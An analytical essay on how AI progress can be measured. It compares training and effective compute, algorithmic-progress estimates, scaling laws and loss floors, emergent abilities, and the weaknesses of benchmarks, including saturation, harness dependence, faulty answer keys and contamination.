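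The answer also depends on what counts as training compute. The usual figure covers only the final run that produces the model, not the experiments before it. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. Epoch AI thinks that GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5 if experiments are included, since OpenAI's spending on research compute was set to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. A developer may also use a large model to write training text for a small one, and there is no agreed rule on whether the small model's total should include the large model's compute.

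A forecaster could count all of a company's computing power instead. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, though the compute used in its flagship training run fell during part of that time. But in 2025 about half of OpenAI's computing power went to inference, mostly answering customers, which does not make the next model better. Reasoning models raise a further problem, because the same model, with the same training compute, can get different scores depending on how long it works.

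Epoch AI expected the dip to be temporary because post-training compute was growing so fast that it would soon rival pre-training compute, after which further growth would again mean larger training runs. It predicted that the next flagship, GPT-6, would probably take more compute than GPT-4.5. Even if that is right, a chart of training compute would have shown a decline in a year when the models improved quickly.

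### Effective compute

Many forecasters account for better algorithms by using effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from those algorithms. If a new method reaches the same result as an old one with a third of the compute, its gain is 3. A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP with the new method then counts as 3 × 10²⁵ effective FLOP relative to the old method.

The adjustment resembles how economists corrected computer prices for quality, and it is just as hard to measure. Ideally, researchers would train models of many sizes with the old and new methods and compare the compute each method needs for the same result. This would cost too much at the frontier, so they mostly rely on records of past models. But newer models usually had both better methods and more compute, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

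*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the usual way of measuring algorithmic progress in AI to the way economists measure productivity. Economists subtract the expected effect of growth in labour and capital from the growth in output, and call the rest productivity growth. Similarly, the AI improvement that extra compute does not explain is counted as "algorithmic progress", so any mistake about the effect of compute ends up in that figure.

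The *Rosetta Stone* paper shows how this works. Epoch AI assumes that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F in this way:

C = k × ln F + b

Here ln is the natural logarithm, k is how much capability extra compute adds, and b is the quality of the method. To find k, the researchers used families of models that Meta had trained in the same way at different sizes, so that only compute varied. They then calculated b for every model and measured how fast it rose among the best ones. With k at 0.168 and b rising by 0.297 a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168) each year, or about 6.

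That estimate is very sensitive to k, and the three families gave different values.

| Model family | k | Fall in compute needed per year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5x | 2x to 10x |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4x | 1x to 10x |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20x | 7x to 50x |

When k is low, compute explains less of the improvement and algorithms explain more. Epoch AI is suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but found no good reason to discard it, so the full range of estimates for algorithmic progress runs from 1x to 50x. A value of 1x would mean no algorithmic progress, which is hard to believe given GPT-5.

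### Why the estimates run from 3 to 60

The standard figure before this was about 3x a year. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated it by fitting statistical models to data on language models from 2012 to 2023. Other researchers have asked similar questions about different models and dates.

| Source | What the estimate covers | Gain per year | Range |
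|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Pre-training of language models, 2012 to 2023 | 3x | |
| Epoch AI | The most capable models at each date | 6x | 1x to 50x |
| Epoch AI | The models with the best methods at each date | 9x | 3x to 40x |
| MIRI | Catching up with earlier models, 2023 to 2025 | | 16x to 60x |

The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to match an earlier model. MIRI fitted a line through the models that used training compute most efficiently at each date. Its estimate includes post-training, which Ho and colleagues left out, and covers the years when reasoning models arrived.

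Much of the disagreement is therefore about what to measure. Developers who are catching up know that the result is possible and can copy published methods. They can also train a small model on a stronger one's answers (distillation). The compute that went into the stronger model is then not counted, so Epoch AI left distilled models out. In a LessWrong discussion of MIRI's result, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who worked on the *Rosetta Stone* paper, agreed that 3x is too low for catch-up progress.

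Benchmark scores can also overstate how good later models are, because developers tune them to well-known tests and test questions leak into training data. That would raise both Epoch AI's figure and MIRI's. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change certain estimates by nearly a factor of ten. Epoch AI also suspects that most of the gain comes from better training data. If so, "algorithmic progress" is the wrong name for it, and a fair test of an old method would need the old data as well.

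These differences compound quickly. Over two years, physical compute that grows 5x a year grows 25x. The table multiplies that by the algorithmic gain.

| Algorithmic gain per year | Gain over two years | Growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1x | 25x |
| 3x | 9x | 225x |
| 6x | 36x | 900x |
| 16x | 256x | 6,400x |
| 60x | 3,600x | 90,000x |

Physical compute is the same in every row, so a claim such as "effective compute grew 900-fold" depends mostly on the estimate of algorithmic gain.

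### The gain depends on the reference point

Algorithmic gains are always relative to a task. For computer vision, Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* cites a historical rate of 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, or about 2.5x, with a range from 1.8x to 6x. The model adjusts this rate with a separate multiplier when forecasting advanced AI, because progress on image recognition may not transfer to other kinds of work.

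The compute saved by a newer method also depends on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) compares older and newer methods at different amounts of compute. It compares the LSTM, an older network design that reads text one token after another, with the Transformer, the design behind most current language models. It also compares the older Kaplan rule and the newer Chinchilla rule for dividing a compute budget between a larger model and more training text. In both cases the newer method saved more at larger scales. Developers at the compute frontier gained efficiency by factors in the tens of thousands, while developers of small models gained about as much as they did from better hardware.

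Ho and colleagues tested whether better methods changed the rate at which returns grow with scale, as well as saving a fixed proportion of compute. They found an effect close to zero. A model in which better methods changed only that rate fitted new data about as badly as a model with no progress at all, so they dropped that model. But the effect is hard to detect in the historical record, because methods improved as scale grew. Controlled comparisons like those of Gundlach and colleagues are better evidence, though they cover only some of the changes in method.

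If the gains from better algorithms depend on scale, we can't treat compute and algorithms as separate factors and multiply them. The usual assumption is C = A × T, where T is training compute, A is the quality of the algorithms and C is the result. The appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives an extreme alternative, C = min(A, T) × T, in which better algorithms help only while there is enough compute to use them.

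Suppose T is 100 and A is 10, so both formulas give 1,000. If researchers then improve the algorithms a hundredfold, raising A to 1,000, the usual formula gives 100,000 and the alternative gives only 10,000. Under the alternative, gaining the other 90,000 requires more compute.

This affects forecasts in which compute growth slows, perhaps because chips or electricity run short. Gundlach and colleagues point out that many forecasts assume steady efficiency gains at any level of compute. According to their findings, a limit on compute would slow algorithmic progress too. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, by a member of a University of Chicago team, adds that the largest past advances needed a great deal of compute to develop and validate. The appendix suggests, more hopefully, that researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because growing compute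 made those methods worth looking for. With less compute, they might have looked for others.

The date of the reference method also matters, and the comparison can break down over long periods. GPT-4 scored 1.60 on Epoch AI's scale, 1.05 below GPT-5. With k at 0.168, matching GPT-5 using GPT-4's methods would take e^(1.05/0.168), or about 520, times GPT-4's compute. That is roughly 1.1 × 10²⁸ FLOP, more than twenty times the compute of the Grok 4 run. The factor is about 190 with the k from LLaMA 2 and about 6,300 with the k from LLaMA 3.1.

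Nobody has trained such a model, so these figures are extrapolations. Under Epoch AI's formula, enough compute can reach any capability with any method, so the formula always gives an answer. In reality, an old method may level off. If it could not reach the result at any scale, its compute requirement would be infinite, and the algorithmic gain would be infinite or meaningless. The same problem arises if the world has too little text to train the larger model. Effective compute works best over short periods and for results that both methods can reach, but a law of AI progress would have to cover decades.

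### Ten times the compute is not ten times the capability

Even a perfect measure of effective compute would measure only an input to AI progress. Under Epoch AI's formula, multiplying compute by ten adds 0.168 × ln 10, or about 0.39, to a model's capability, a little over a third of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Equal multiples of compute add equal amounts of capability, and the capability scale has no true zero.

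The same formula puts the two sources of progress on one scale. Fivefold growth in compute adds about 0.27 a year, and better methods add about 0.30. Together they make 0.57, which should be close to the observed 0.55 because the contribution from methods is what remains after subtracting the effect of compute. On this estimate, methods account for about half of recent progress. In its 2024 analysis of training compute, Epoch AI attributed about two-thirds of the improvement in language models over the previous decade to greater scale.

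Other measures of output also rise more slowly than compute. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025) treats AI research as an industry that turns computing power and researchers' labour into results. It infers the weight of each from how US research organisations divide their income between staff and capital. Computing power gets a weight of only 0.20, so ten times the computing power with the same number of researchers yields about 1.6 times the output. This fits the paper's long-run data, in which scientific papers and patents doubled about every ten years while computing resources doubled every two.

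Douglas and Verstyuk's index of benchmark results grew faster than papers and patents, doubling every two and a half to three years. They suggest that AI's share of all computing, which their calculation holds constant, has risen, and that better algorithms may help benchmark scores more than papers and patents. The return to compute therefore depends on which output they count, and none of their outputs grew as fast as compute has grown in recent training runs.

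## Can a model's prediction error serve?

During pre-training, developers use compute to lower the model's prediction loss. Unlike compute, the loss describes the finished model. It also falls as compute increases, and this relationship is more regular than for any other measure of what models can do.

### Nats, perplexity and bits per character

The model gives each token of a test text a probability, based on the tokens before it. Its loss on a token is minus the natural logarithm of that probability, measured in nats. The average loss over the text is the cross-entropy loss. Some researchers use base-2 logarithms instead, which give the loss in bits.

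| Probability of the right token | Loss in nats | Loss in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 3.32 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 6.64 |

A model that has learned nothing and assigns equal probability to every token in a 32,000-token vocabulary has a loss of ln 32,000, or 10.37 nats. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) uses this as the starting value for one well-known set of models.

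Perplexity is e raised to the loss. A loss of 2 nats gives a perplexity of about 7.4, so the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing with equal probability among about 7.4 tokens.

Bits per character is a model's total loss on a text, in bits, divided by the number of characters instead of tokens. (Bits per byte is the same number for plain English, where each character is one byte.) The unit corresponds to file size, because any model that predicts text can be used to compress it. A compression program gives short codes to tokens the model gives a high probability and long codes to the rest. With a model that averages one bit per character, the program could store a million characters in about 125 kilobytes, an eighth of the usual size.

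### The scaling laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. They found that the loss L fell as a power of the training compute C:

L ∝ C^(−0.05)

Each doubling of compute cut the loss by about 3.4%, and the pattern held over eight orders of magnitude. Kaplan and colleagues noted that it must flatten out before the loss reaches zero. Even a perfect predictor would have some loss, because a writer can have several good choices for the next word.

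Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, added a floor to the formula. They trained more than 400 models and fitted

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss of an ideal predictor, and the rest, L − E, is the reducible loss. If a developer divides the compute between N and D in the best way, the reducible loss falls as a power of compute:

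L − E = K × C^(−a)

Halving the reducible loss therefore takes 2^(1/a) times the compute. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) re-analysed the data of Hoffmann and colleagues and estimated a at 0.178 with this formula and 0.16 with a more flexible method. With these values, a halving takes about 49 or 76 times the compute. If training compute grows fivefold a year, that growth alone would halve the reducible loss about every two and a half years.

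This is the closest thing AI has to a technology law, and it has passed a test. Hoffmann and colleagues' analysis implied that Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, was about four times too large for its compute budget and should have been trained on four times as much text. They trained such a model, Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and the same compute, and it beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks.

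The pattern also appears outside language. Barkeshli and colleagues trained small networks to predict the next step of a random walk, a path that moves at random between connected points. The data contained no power laws, but the loss still followed one. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) says that the reason for the power law in loss "remains unclear", and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the law as a "local empirical model" whose slope can differ between sets of experiments.

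The details have been less stable than the general shape. For a tenfold increase in compute, Kaplan and colleagues advised making the model 5.5 times as large and the training text 1.8 times as long, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues advised increasing both by a factor of about 3.2. Barkeshli and colleagues got results close to both from the same small networks, depending on whether they counted the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into numbers that the network can use.

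### Most of the loss is a floor

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 245 data points from a chart in Hoffmann and colleagues' paper and found that the published fit was wrong. The fitting program had stopped too early, and the paper had rounded the exponents too far. The correction changes how much of the loss a developer can still remove. For Chinchilla, the two formulas give these values in nats per token:

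| Fit | Floor | Reducible loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 1.69 | 0.23 | 1.92 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 0.16 | 1.97 |

Total loss differs by less than 3%, but reducible loss differs by nearly half. This matters for the test of meaningful ratios. Loss has a true zero, but no model can reach it, and the scaling law describes how far loss is above a minimum that researchers can only estimate.

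With the corrected fit, only about 8% of Chinchilla's loss was reducible. Multiplying its compute by 49 would halve that part, lowering total loss from 1.97 to 1.90 and perplexity from 7.2 to 6.7. Such a training run would take about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. A chart of total loss would show a slight decline over a period in which the models became far more useful.

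The floor isn't a constant of English either. Barkeshli and colleagues point out that natural language has no intrinsic entropy, since no known process generates it. Using small networks that saw at most 100 tokens at a time, they found a floor of about 3.2 nats on educational web pages.

### Comparing losses between models

Losses per token are not comparable between models that split text into tokens differently. Suppose model A has a loss of 2.0 nats per token and its tokens average four characters, while model B has a loss of 1.6 nats and its tokens average three. B has the lower loss per token, but A needs fewer bits per character (0.72 against 0.77). Bits per character solves this problem, which is why *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses it. The paper also gives every model the same amount of preceding text, 1,900 tokens, because a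 longer context makes prediction easier.

Testers still have to choose a text. A model can be good at predicting web pages and worse at predicting computer code, and there is no neutral mixture of the two. Kaplan and colleagues found that testing on a different kind of text added a roughly constant amount to the loss. If that holds, the choice of text shifts the whole curve without changing its shape much, so it matters less for measuring a trend than for comparing two models.

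Loss is hard to game because testers can collect new text that no model has seen. Huang and colleagues found that about three million characters were enough for a stable result.

### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Loss falls smoothly, but some abilities don't seem to improve that way. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, and argued that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models.

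Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, that many of the jumps come from the scoring rule. When they tested GPT-3 models on arithmetic, performance seemed to jump if they counted only fully correct answers, but improved gradually if they gave credit for nearly right ones. Exact scoring can produce a jump because, if each token in a ten-token answer has the same independent chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is the tenth power of that chance.

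| Chance per token | Loss per token (nats) | Chance of a fully correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.1% |
| 70% | 0.36 | 3% |
| 80% | 0.22 | 11% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 35% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 90% |

Raising per-token accuracy from 50% to 70% is a large improvement that the last column barely shows. But someone who needs the whole answer to be right benefits little from these early gains, so the jump may be real for the user even if nothing sudden happens inside the model.

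Later work found that the scoring rule does not explain every sudden jump in ability. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compared models by their pre-training loss instead of their size. Loss predicted performance on other tasks, whatever the model's size or amount of training text. But on some tasks, models did no better than random guessing until their loss fell below a threshold, even with a scoring rule that gave gradual credit. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) also concludes that smoother scoring removes some jumps and leaves others. In some experiments, training runs that differed only in their random seed fell into two groups.

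This evidence favours loss over compute as a predictor, but it also shows a limit to forecasting with loss. While a model's loss is above the threshold, reducing it brings no visible gain on the task, and a forecaster can't locate the threshold from models that are all above it.

### Does lower loss mean higher scores?

Huang and colleagues tested the link between loss and ability by comparing how well 31 public models compressed recent web pages, code and mathematics papers with the models' scores on 12 benchmarks. The relation was close to a straight line, with a correlation of −0.93 between bits per character and the average score. A typical model's average score was about three percentage points off the line. Three models from Alibaba's Qwen family scored higher in mathematics than their compression predicted, and a separate check suggested that they had seen test questions in training.

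The correlation was much weaker when the text did not match the task, such as when Huang and colleagues compared mathematics scores with the compression of web pages, or general-knowledge scores with the compression of code. They also studied only well-trained models, leaving out any whose abilities had not yet emerged, so the straight line describes only part of the range of models.

Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, found a different curve with newer coding models. They gave each model a little extra training in the answer format, so that badly formatted answers would not lower its score, then tested the models on writing, repairing and explaining code in several programming languages. Bits per character was linearly related to the logarithm of the score, with a correlation of −0.956, and fitted the score itself less well. They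 suggest that Huang and colleagues had seen only one end of a logarithmic curve, where it looks straight.

Each equal fall in loss adds the same number of points to a score if Huang and colleagues are right, or multiplies the score by the same factor if Xuyang and colleagues are right. Neither pattern can continue indefinitely, because scores stop at 100%. The essay on y-axes compares loss to human reaction time, since we wouldn't call a person who reacts twice as fast twice as intelligent.

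### From loss to indistinguishable text

Barnett and Besiroglu proposed a bolder way to give loss a practical meaning in 2023, in what they called the Direct Approach. Imagine a judge who reads a text and has to decide whether a person or a model wrote it. The reducible loss measures how far the model's predictions are from those of an ideal predictor, so it also measures how much evidence each token gives the judge. An ideal judge who wants odds of 100 to 1 needs about

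ln(100) / (L − E)

tokens. For Chinchilla, with a reducible loss of 0.157, that is about 29 tokens. Human judges are slower, and Epoch AI's forecasting model, which uses the framework, assumes they need about 53 times as many. That makes about 1,600 tokens.

As the reducible loss falls, the judge needs a longer text to tell the model's writing from a human's. Barnett and Besiroglu reasoned that if a model could write whole scientific papers that judges could not tell from an expert's, it could probably automate much of the work behind them. The scaling law then gives the compute needed for any length of text. The table uses the corrected fit, the methods of 2022 and odds of 100 to 1.

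| Text needed to tell model from human | Reducible loss (nats) | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,600 tokens | 0.157 | 6 × 10²³ |
| 5,600 tokens (an average paper) | 0.044 | 8 × 10²⁶ |
| 21,000 tokens | 0.012 | 1 × 10³⁰ |
| 222,000 tokens | 0.0011 | 7 × 10³⁵ |

Epoch AI's 80% interval for the length that would matter was 2,000 to 222,000 tokens. Combining this with projections of spending, chips and algorithms, it calculated a 57% chance that by 2030 there would be AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. It called its inputs "illustrative and highly speculative guesses" and said the forecast was not its overall view.

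The human slowdown factor is the weakest input. Epoch AI took it from an internal poll, with a 15th percentile of about 10 and an 85th of 290. For a paper of average length, the required compute is about 10³¹ FLOP at the first value and 6 × 10²² FLOP at the second. The lower figure is less than OpenAI used to train GPT-3, which could not write a convincing scientific paper. Epoch AI did adjust its estimates for the fact that training runs of around 10²⁵ FLOP had not produced such AI.

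The scaling law is another weak point. Epoch AI used Hoffmann and colleagues' rounded exponents, which Besiroglu and colleagues later showed to be faulty. With those exponents, a text ten times as long takes about 3 million times the compute, but with the corrected ones it takes about 400,000 times. The longest texts also require a reducible loss of about 0.001 nats, far smaller than the standard error of 0.03 on the irreducible loss.

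Even with perfect inputs, the method would tell forecasters less than they want to know. The loss measures how well a model predicts text that people wrote, but the judge reads text that the model wrote, where an early mistake can affect everything after it. A model may also do useful research without writing like a person, so Epoch AI treats the compute figure as a soft upper bound and shifted its estimates downward.

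### Improvements that the loss leaves out

Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning have weakened the link between loss and ability. To measure loss, a tester gives the model an existing text and checks how well it predicts each next token. The model can't work through a problem for thousands of tokens before it answers, so the loss doesn't reflect any gain from doing so.

Post-training can make the loss worse. Huang and colleagues left fine-tuned models out of their study because such models have learned to answer requests and no longer predict arbitrary text. Reasoning models have made it hard to defend a belief the study cited as common in 2024, that a model acquires its intelligence in pre-training and changes little afterwards. If the scaling law holds for both GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, the smaller training run behind GPT-5 probably left it with the higher pre-training loss, and a chart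 of loss would wrongly rank GPT-5 below GPT-4.5.

Outsiders cannot check this for the leading commercial models. Calculating a loss requires the probability that the model gave to every token of a text, and the developers of these models generally publish benchmark results but not losses that can be compared across companies. All 31 models in Huang and colleagues' study were public.

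## Can benchmark scores serve?

Developers of the leading models rarely publish losses, but they publish benchmark scores with nearly every release. A score measures the finished model, including the effects of post-training and any reasoning before it answers, so it reflects improvements that the loss misses. Anyone with access to the model can repeat the test without knowing how the developer built it. Scores are also easy to understand, since a model that scores 40% solved four tasks in ten.

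### Most tests last a few years at best

Epoch AI reports that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. Its data on three maths tests show how this happens. GSM8K consists of school word problems, OTIS Mock AIME imitates an American high-school competition, and FrontierMath is much harder, with some problems at research level. A blank cell means Epoch AI's table lists no score.

| Model | Released | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath |
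|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B | February 2023 | 21% | | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 92% | 1% | |
| GPT-4o | November 2024 | | 6% | 0% |
| o3 | April 2025 | | 84% | 10% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | | 91% | 27% |

A test can separate models only while they score well above zero and well below the maximum. GSM8K separated LLaMA-13B from GPT-4, but GPT-4 scored so high that later models could improve on it by only eight points. On the competition test, GPT-4 and GPT-4o both scored close to zero, and GPT-5 scored close to the maximum nine months after GPT-4o.

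Harder tests have not lasted much longer. The best score on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, was about 5% at its launch in July 2025, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98% and treats as the ceiling. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) advises designers to launch tests on which frontier models score between 0.1% and 10%, to leave room for improvement. Tier 4 met that standard, but a model came close to a perfect score within 14 months.

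Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured saturation across 60 text benchmarks. They compared the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with SE, the statistical uncertainty of that gap:

saturation index = exp(−((s₁ − s₅) / SE)²)

The index is near 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise. Akhtar and colleagues found an index of 0.7 or more, which they call high saturation, for 29 of the 60 benchmarks. That count depends heavily on how they estimate the noise. To keep very large tests from dominating, they treat a test of n questions as if it had √n questions. Suppose the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best 88% on a test of 1,000 questions. Their method gives an index of 0.94 (very high), but counting all 1,000 questions gives 0.13 (low). When they counted every question, more than four-fifths of the benchmarks moved to a different category,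 though the order from least to most saturated hardly changed.

Older benchmarks in the study were also somewhat more saturated. Keeping the questions private made no clear difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had private questions, so this is weak evidence.

### Why a score cannot grow exponentially

A score that starts at 5% and doubles every three months reaches 80% after a year. It cannot double again, because it cannot exceed 100%. Any score with a maximum must eventually stop doubling, even if the ability it measures keeps improving.

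But a score can look exponential for a while. The table shows a model family whose log-odds of success rise by one unit a year, starting from −4.

| Year | Score | Gain in points | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8% | | |
| 1 | 4.7% | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 11.9% | 7.2 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 26.9% | 15.0 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 50.0% | 23.1 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 73.1% | 23.1 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 88.1% | 15.0 | 1.2 |
| 7 | 95.3% | 7.2 | 1.1 |
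| 8 | 98.2% | 2.9 | 1.0 |

The underlying improvement is the same throughout, but someone who saw only the first three years would report exponential progress. Someone who saw years 3 to 5 would report steady progress, and someone who arrived in year 6 would think AI progress had stalled.

Converting the scores to log-odds turns this series back into a straight line. It can also make comparisons between AI models independent of which questions the tester picked, if the Rasch model holds. *AI Measurement Science*, a Stanford textbook by Truong and Koyejo (2025), explains this model, which assumes that every question separates strong AI models from weak ones equally sharply. Suppose two AI models have abilities of 2 and 1. On an easy question with difficulty −2, they succeed 98% and 95% of the time, and on a harder one with difficulty 1, 73% and 50% of the time. The gap is 3 points on the easy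 question and 23 on the harder one, but the stronger model's odds of success are 2.7 times the weaker one's on both.

Real benchmarks do not share one sharpness, however, and log-odds cannot correct for that. Epoch AI models the score of model m on benchmark b as

score = σ(α × (C − D))

where σ is the logistic curve, C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. The log-odds of the score are therefore α times the difference between C and D, and every benchmark has its own α. LLaMA-13B and GPT-4 are 25 points apart on Epoch AI's index, and GPT-4's log-odds on GSM8K are about 3.8 units higher. GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 24 points apart, but on the competition test the log-odds differ by about 7 units. A unit of log-odds on one test is not the same amount of progress as a unit on another.

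Log-odds also become unstable near a perfect score. The corrected Tier 4 has 43 problems. A model that solves 41 has log-odds of 3.0, one that solves 42 has 3.7, and one that solves all 43 has infinite log-odds.

### One model, two scores on the same day

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive games from the nonprofit ARC Prize in which the AI has to discover the rules by playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September 2026 the model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, at a cost of $26,000, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, at a cost of $19,000.

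A long game produces more text than a model can take in at once, and the two harnesses handle this differently. The Standard harness drops the oldest turns, so the model keeps from them only what it has repeated in its notes. The Provider Adapter replaces old turns with a summary and gives the model back its own earlier reasoning.

Lencevicius (2026), in *When the harness decides success*, tested these differences one at a time with Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on four of the games. The gap between the harnesses was 63 points. Summarising old turns instead of dropping them closed 86% of the gap when the harness still invited the model to take notes, but only 43% when it didn't. In the second case, returning the model's reasoning closed the rest. He ran each set-up only once per game, so these percentages are rough.

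A second experiment by Lencevicius shows the mechanism more clearly. In 200 artificial episodes, a small OpenAI model needed a fact it had seen many steps earlier. When the harness dropped old turns, the model still succeeded every time if it could look the fact up again, but only 7.5% of the time if it could not, which is about the rate expected from guessing among the ten options.

The choice of harness can affect a model's score more than how long the model thinks. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with its reasoning effort set to none, but 62.7% in the Standard harness at maximum effort. The article also corrects a popular comparison, which the site itself had printed, between Astra's 99.9% and the 7.8% of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The 7.8% came from the Standard harness, so the matching figure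 for Astra is 62.7%. OpenAI had already shown in July how much the harness matters for GPT-5.6 Sol, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

Both of Astra's scores are valid. A common harness is fairer for comparing companies, while a developer's own harness is closer to what its customers can get. But measuring a trend requires the same set-up throughout, and a fixed harness would leave out improvements in harnesses, which are part of the progress a forecaster wants to capture.

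On more ordinary tasks, the choice of harness usually has a smaller effect. *Harness-Bench* (2026) compared harnesses on realistic workflows and found that on general tasks the choice changed a model's score by 5.0 to 9.5 points for nine models, and by 39.2 points for Alibaba's Qwen.

A model's score also depends on how much computation it uses to answer. In *ShellBench* (2026), 11 of 12 models scored higher at their highest effort setting than at their lowest, with gains of 0.4 to 19.1 points, while Google's Gemini 4 Carbon lost 4.1. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* notes that the benefit of more thinking time typically levels off. The three leading models in *ShellBench* differed far more in cost than in pass rate, with the average cost per run ranging from $0.19 for GPT-6.1 Sol to $1.10 for GPT-6 Astra. A chart of scores would show no progress if next year's model got the same score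 for a sixth of the price.

### Wrong answer keys and remembered answers

Some benchmarks mark correct answers as wrong. SWE-bench Verified asks models to fix real bugs in software projects and checks each fix by running tests. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the benchmark's problems, chosen because models often failed them. Epoch AI reports that at least 59.4% of these had tests that reject correct solutions. The 138 problems make up 27.6% of the benchmark, so at least 16% of the whole set has this fault. A model that wrote a correct fix every time could therefore score well below 100%.

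FrontierMath also had errors in 42% of its problems, which an update accompanying Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) addressed. The 5% score from July 2025 is for the original 50 problems and the 97.6% score from September 2026 is for the corrected 43, so the two scores come from different tests. The rise is far too large for the corrections to explain, but these scores can't give its exact size.

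*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports that 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, have errors in their official answers. If each error makes the right answer count as wrong, a perfect model would score 93.5%. Forecasters who track the error rate instead would face the same limit, because although an error rate can in principle keep halving, on MMLU it would stop falling at 6.5%.

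Contamination, by contrast, raises scores. Test questions or close copies get into a model's training data, and the model remembers answers that it should have worked out. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) notes that models do markedly worse on new questions written to resemble GSM8K, which probably means that contamination raised the original scores. Margondai and colleagues report that, on SWE-bench, models can often name the faulty file from the bug description alone, and do so far more often for the benchmark's own projects than for others. Bean and colleagues add that a widely used test can lose value even if no question leaks, because developers keep the methods that happen to do well on it.

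Transistor counts had neither problem. Benchmark scores are not hard to game, and this also distorts trends because contamination tends to build up as a benchmark gets older.

### Does a reasoning test measure reasoning?

Truong and Koyejo distinguish scoring from measuring. The height of the mercury in a thermometer measures temperature only because we know how heat makes mercury expand. Nobody has an equally good account of what produces an 86% on MMLU. Researchers call the missing property construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. Truong and Koyejo use a strict definition from the psychometrician Denny Borsboom, which requires that the attribute exist and that differences in it cause the differences in scores. Under this definition, no test can validly measure "reasoning" if it turns out to be a loose collection of separate skills.

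To check how seriously benchmark designers take this, Bean and colleagues worked with 29 expert reviewers to examine 445 papers that introduced benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024.

| Practice | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that it measures this | 53.4% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

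The review found a weakness in nearly every paper. One benchmark, for example, borrows questions from a maths exam taken without calculators. The examiners chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so the score does not predict how well a model handles large numbers. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, including some of the most quoted ones, and it cannot show how inaccurate any particular score is.

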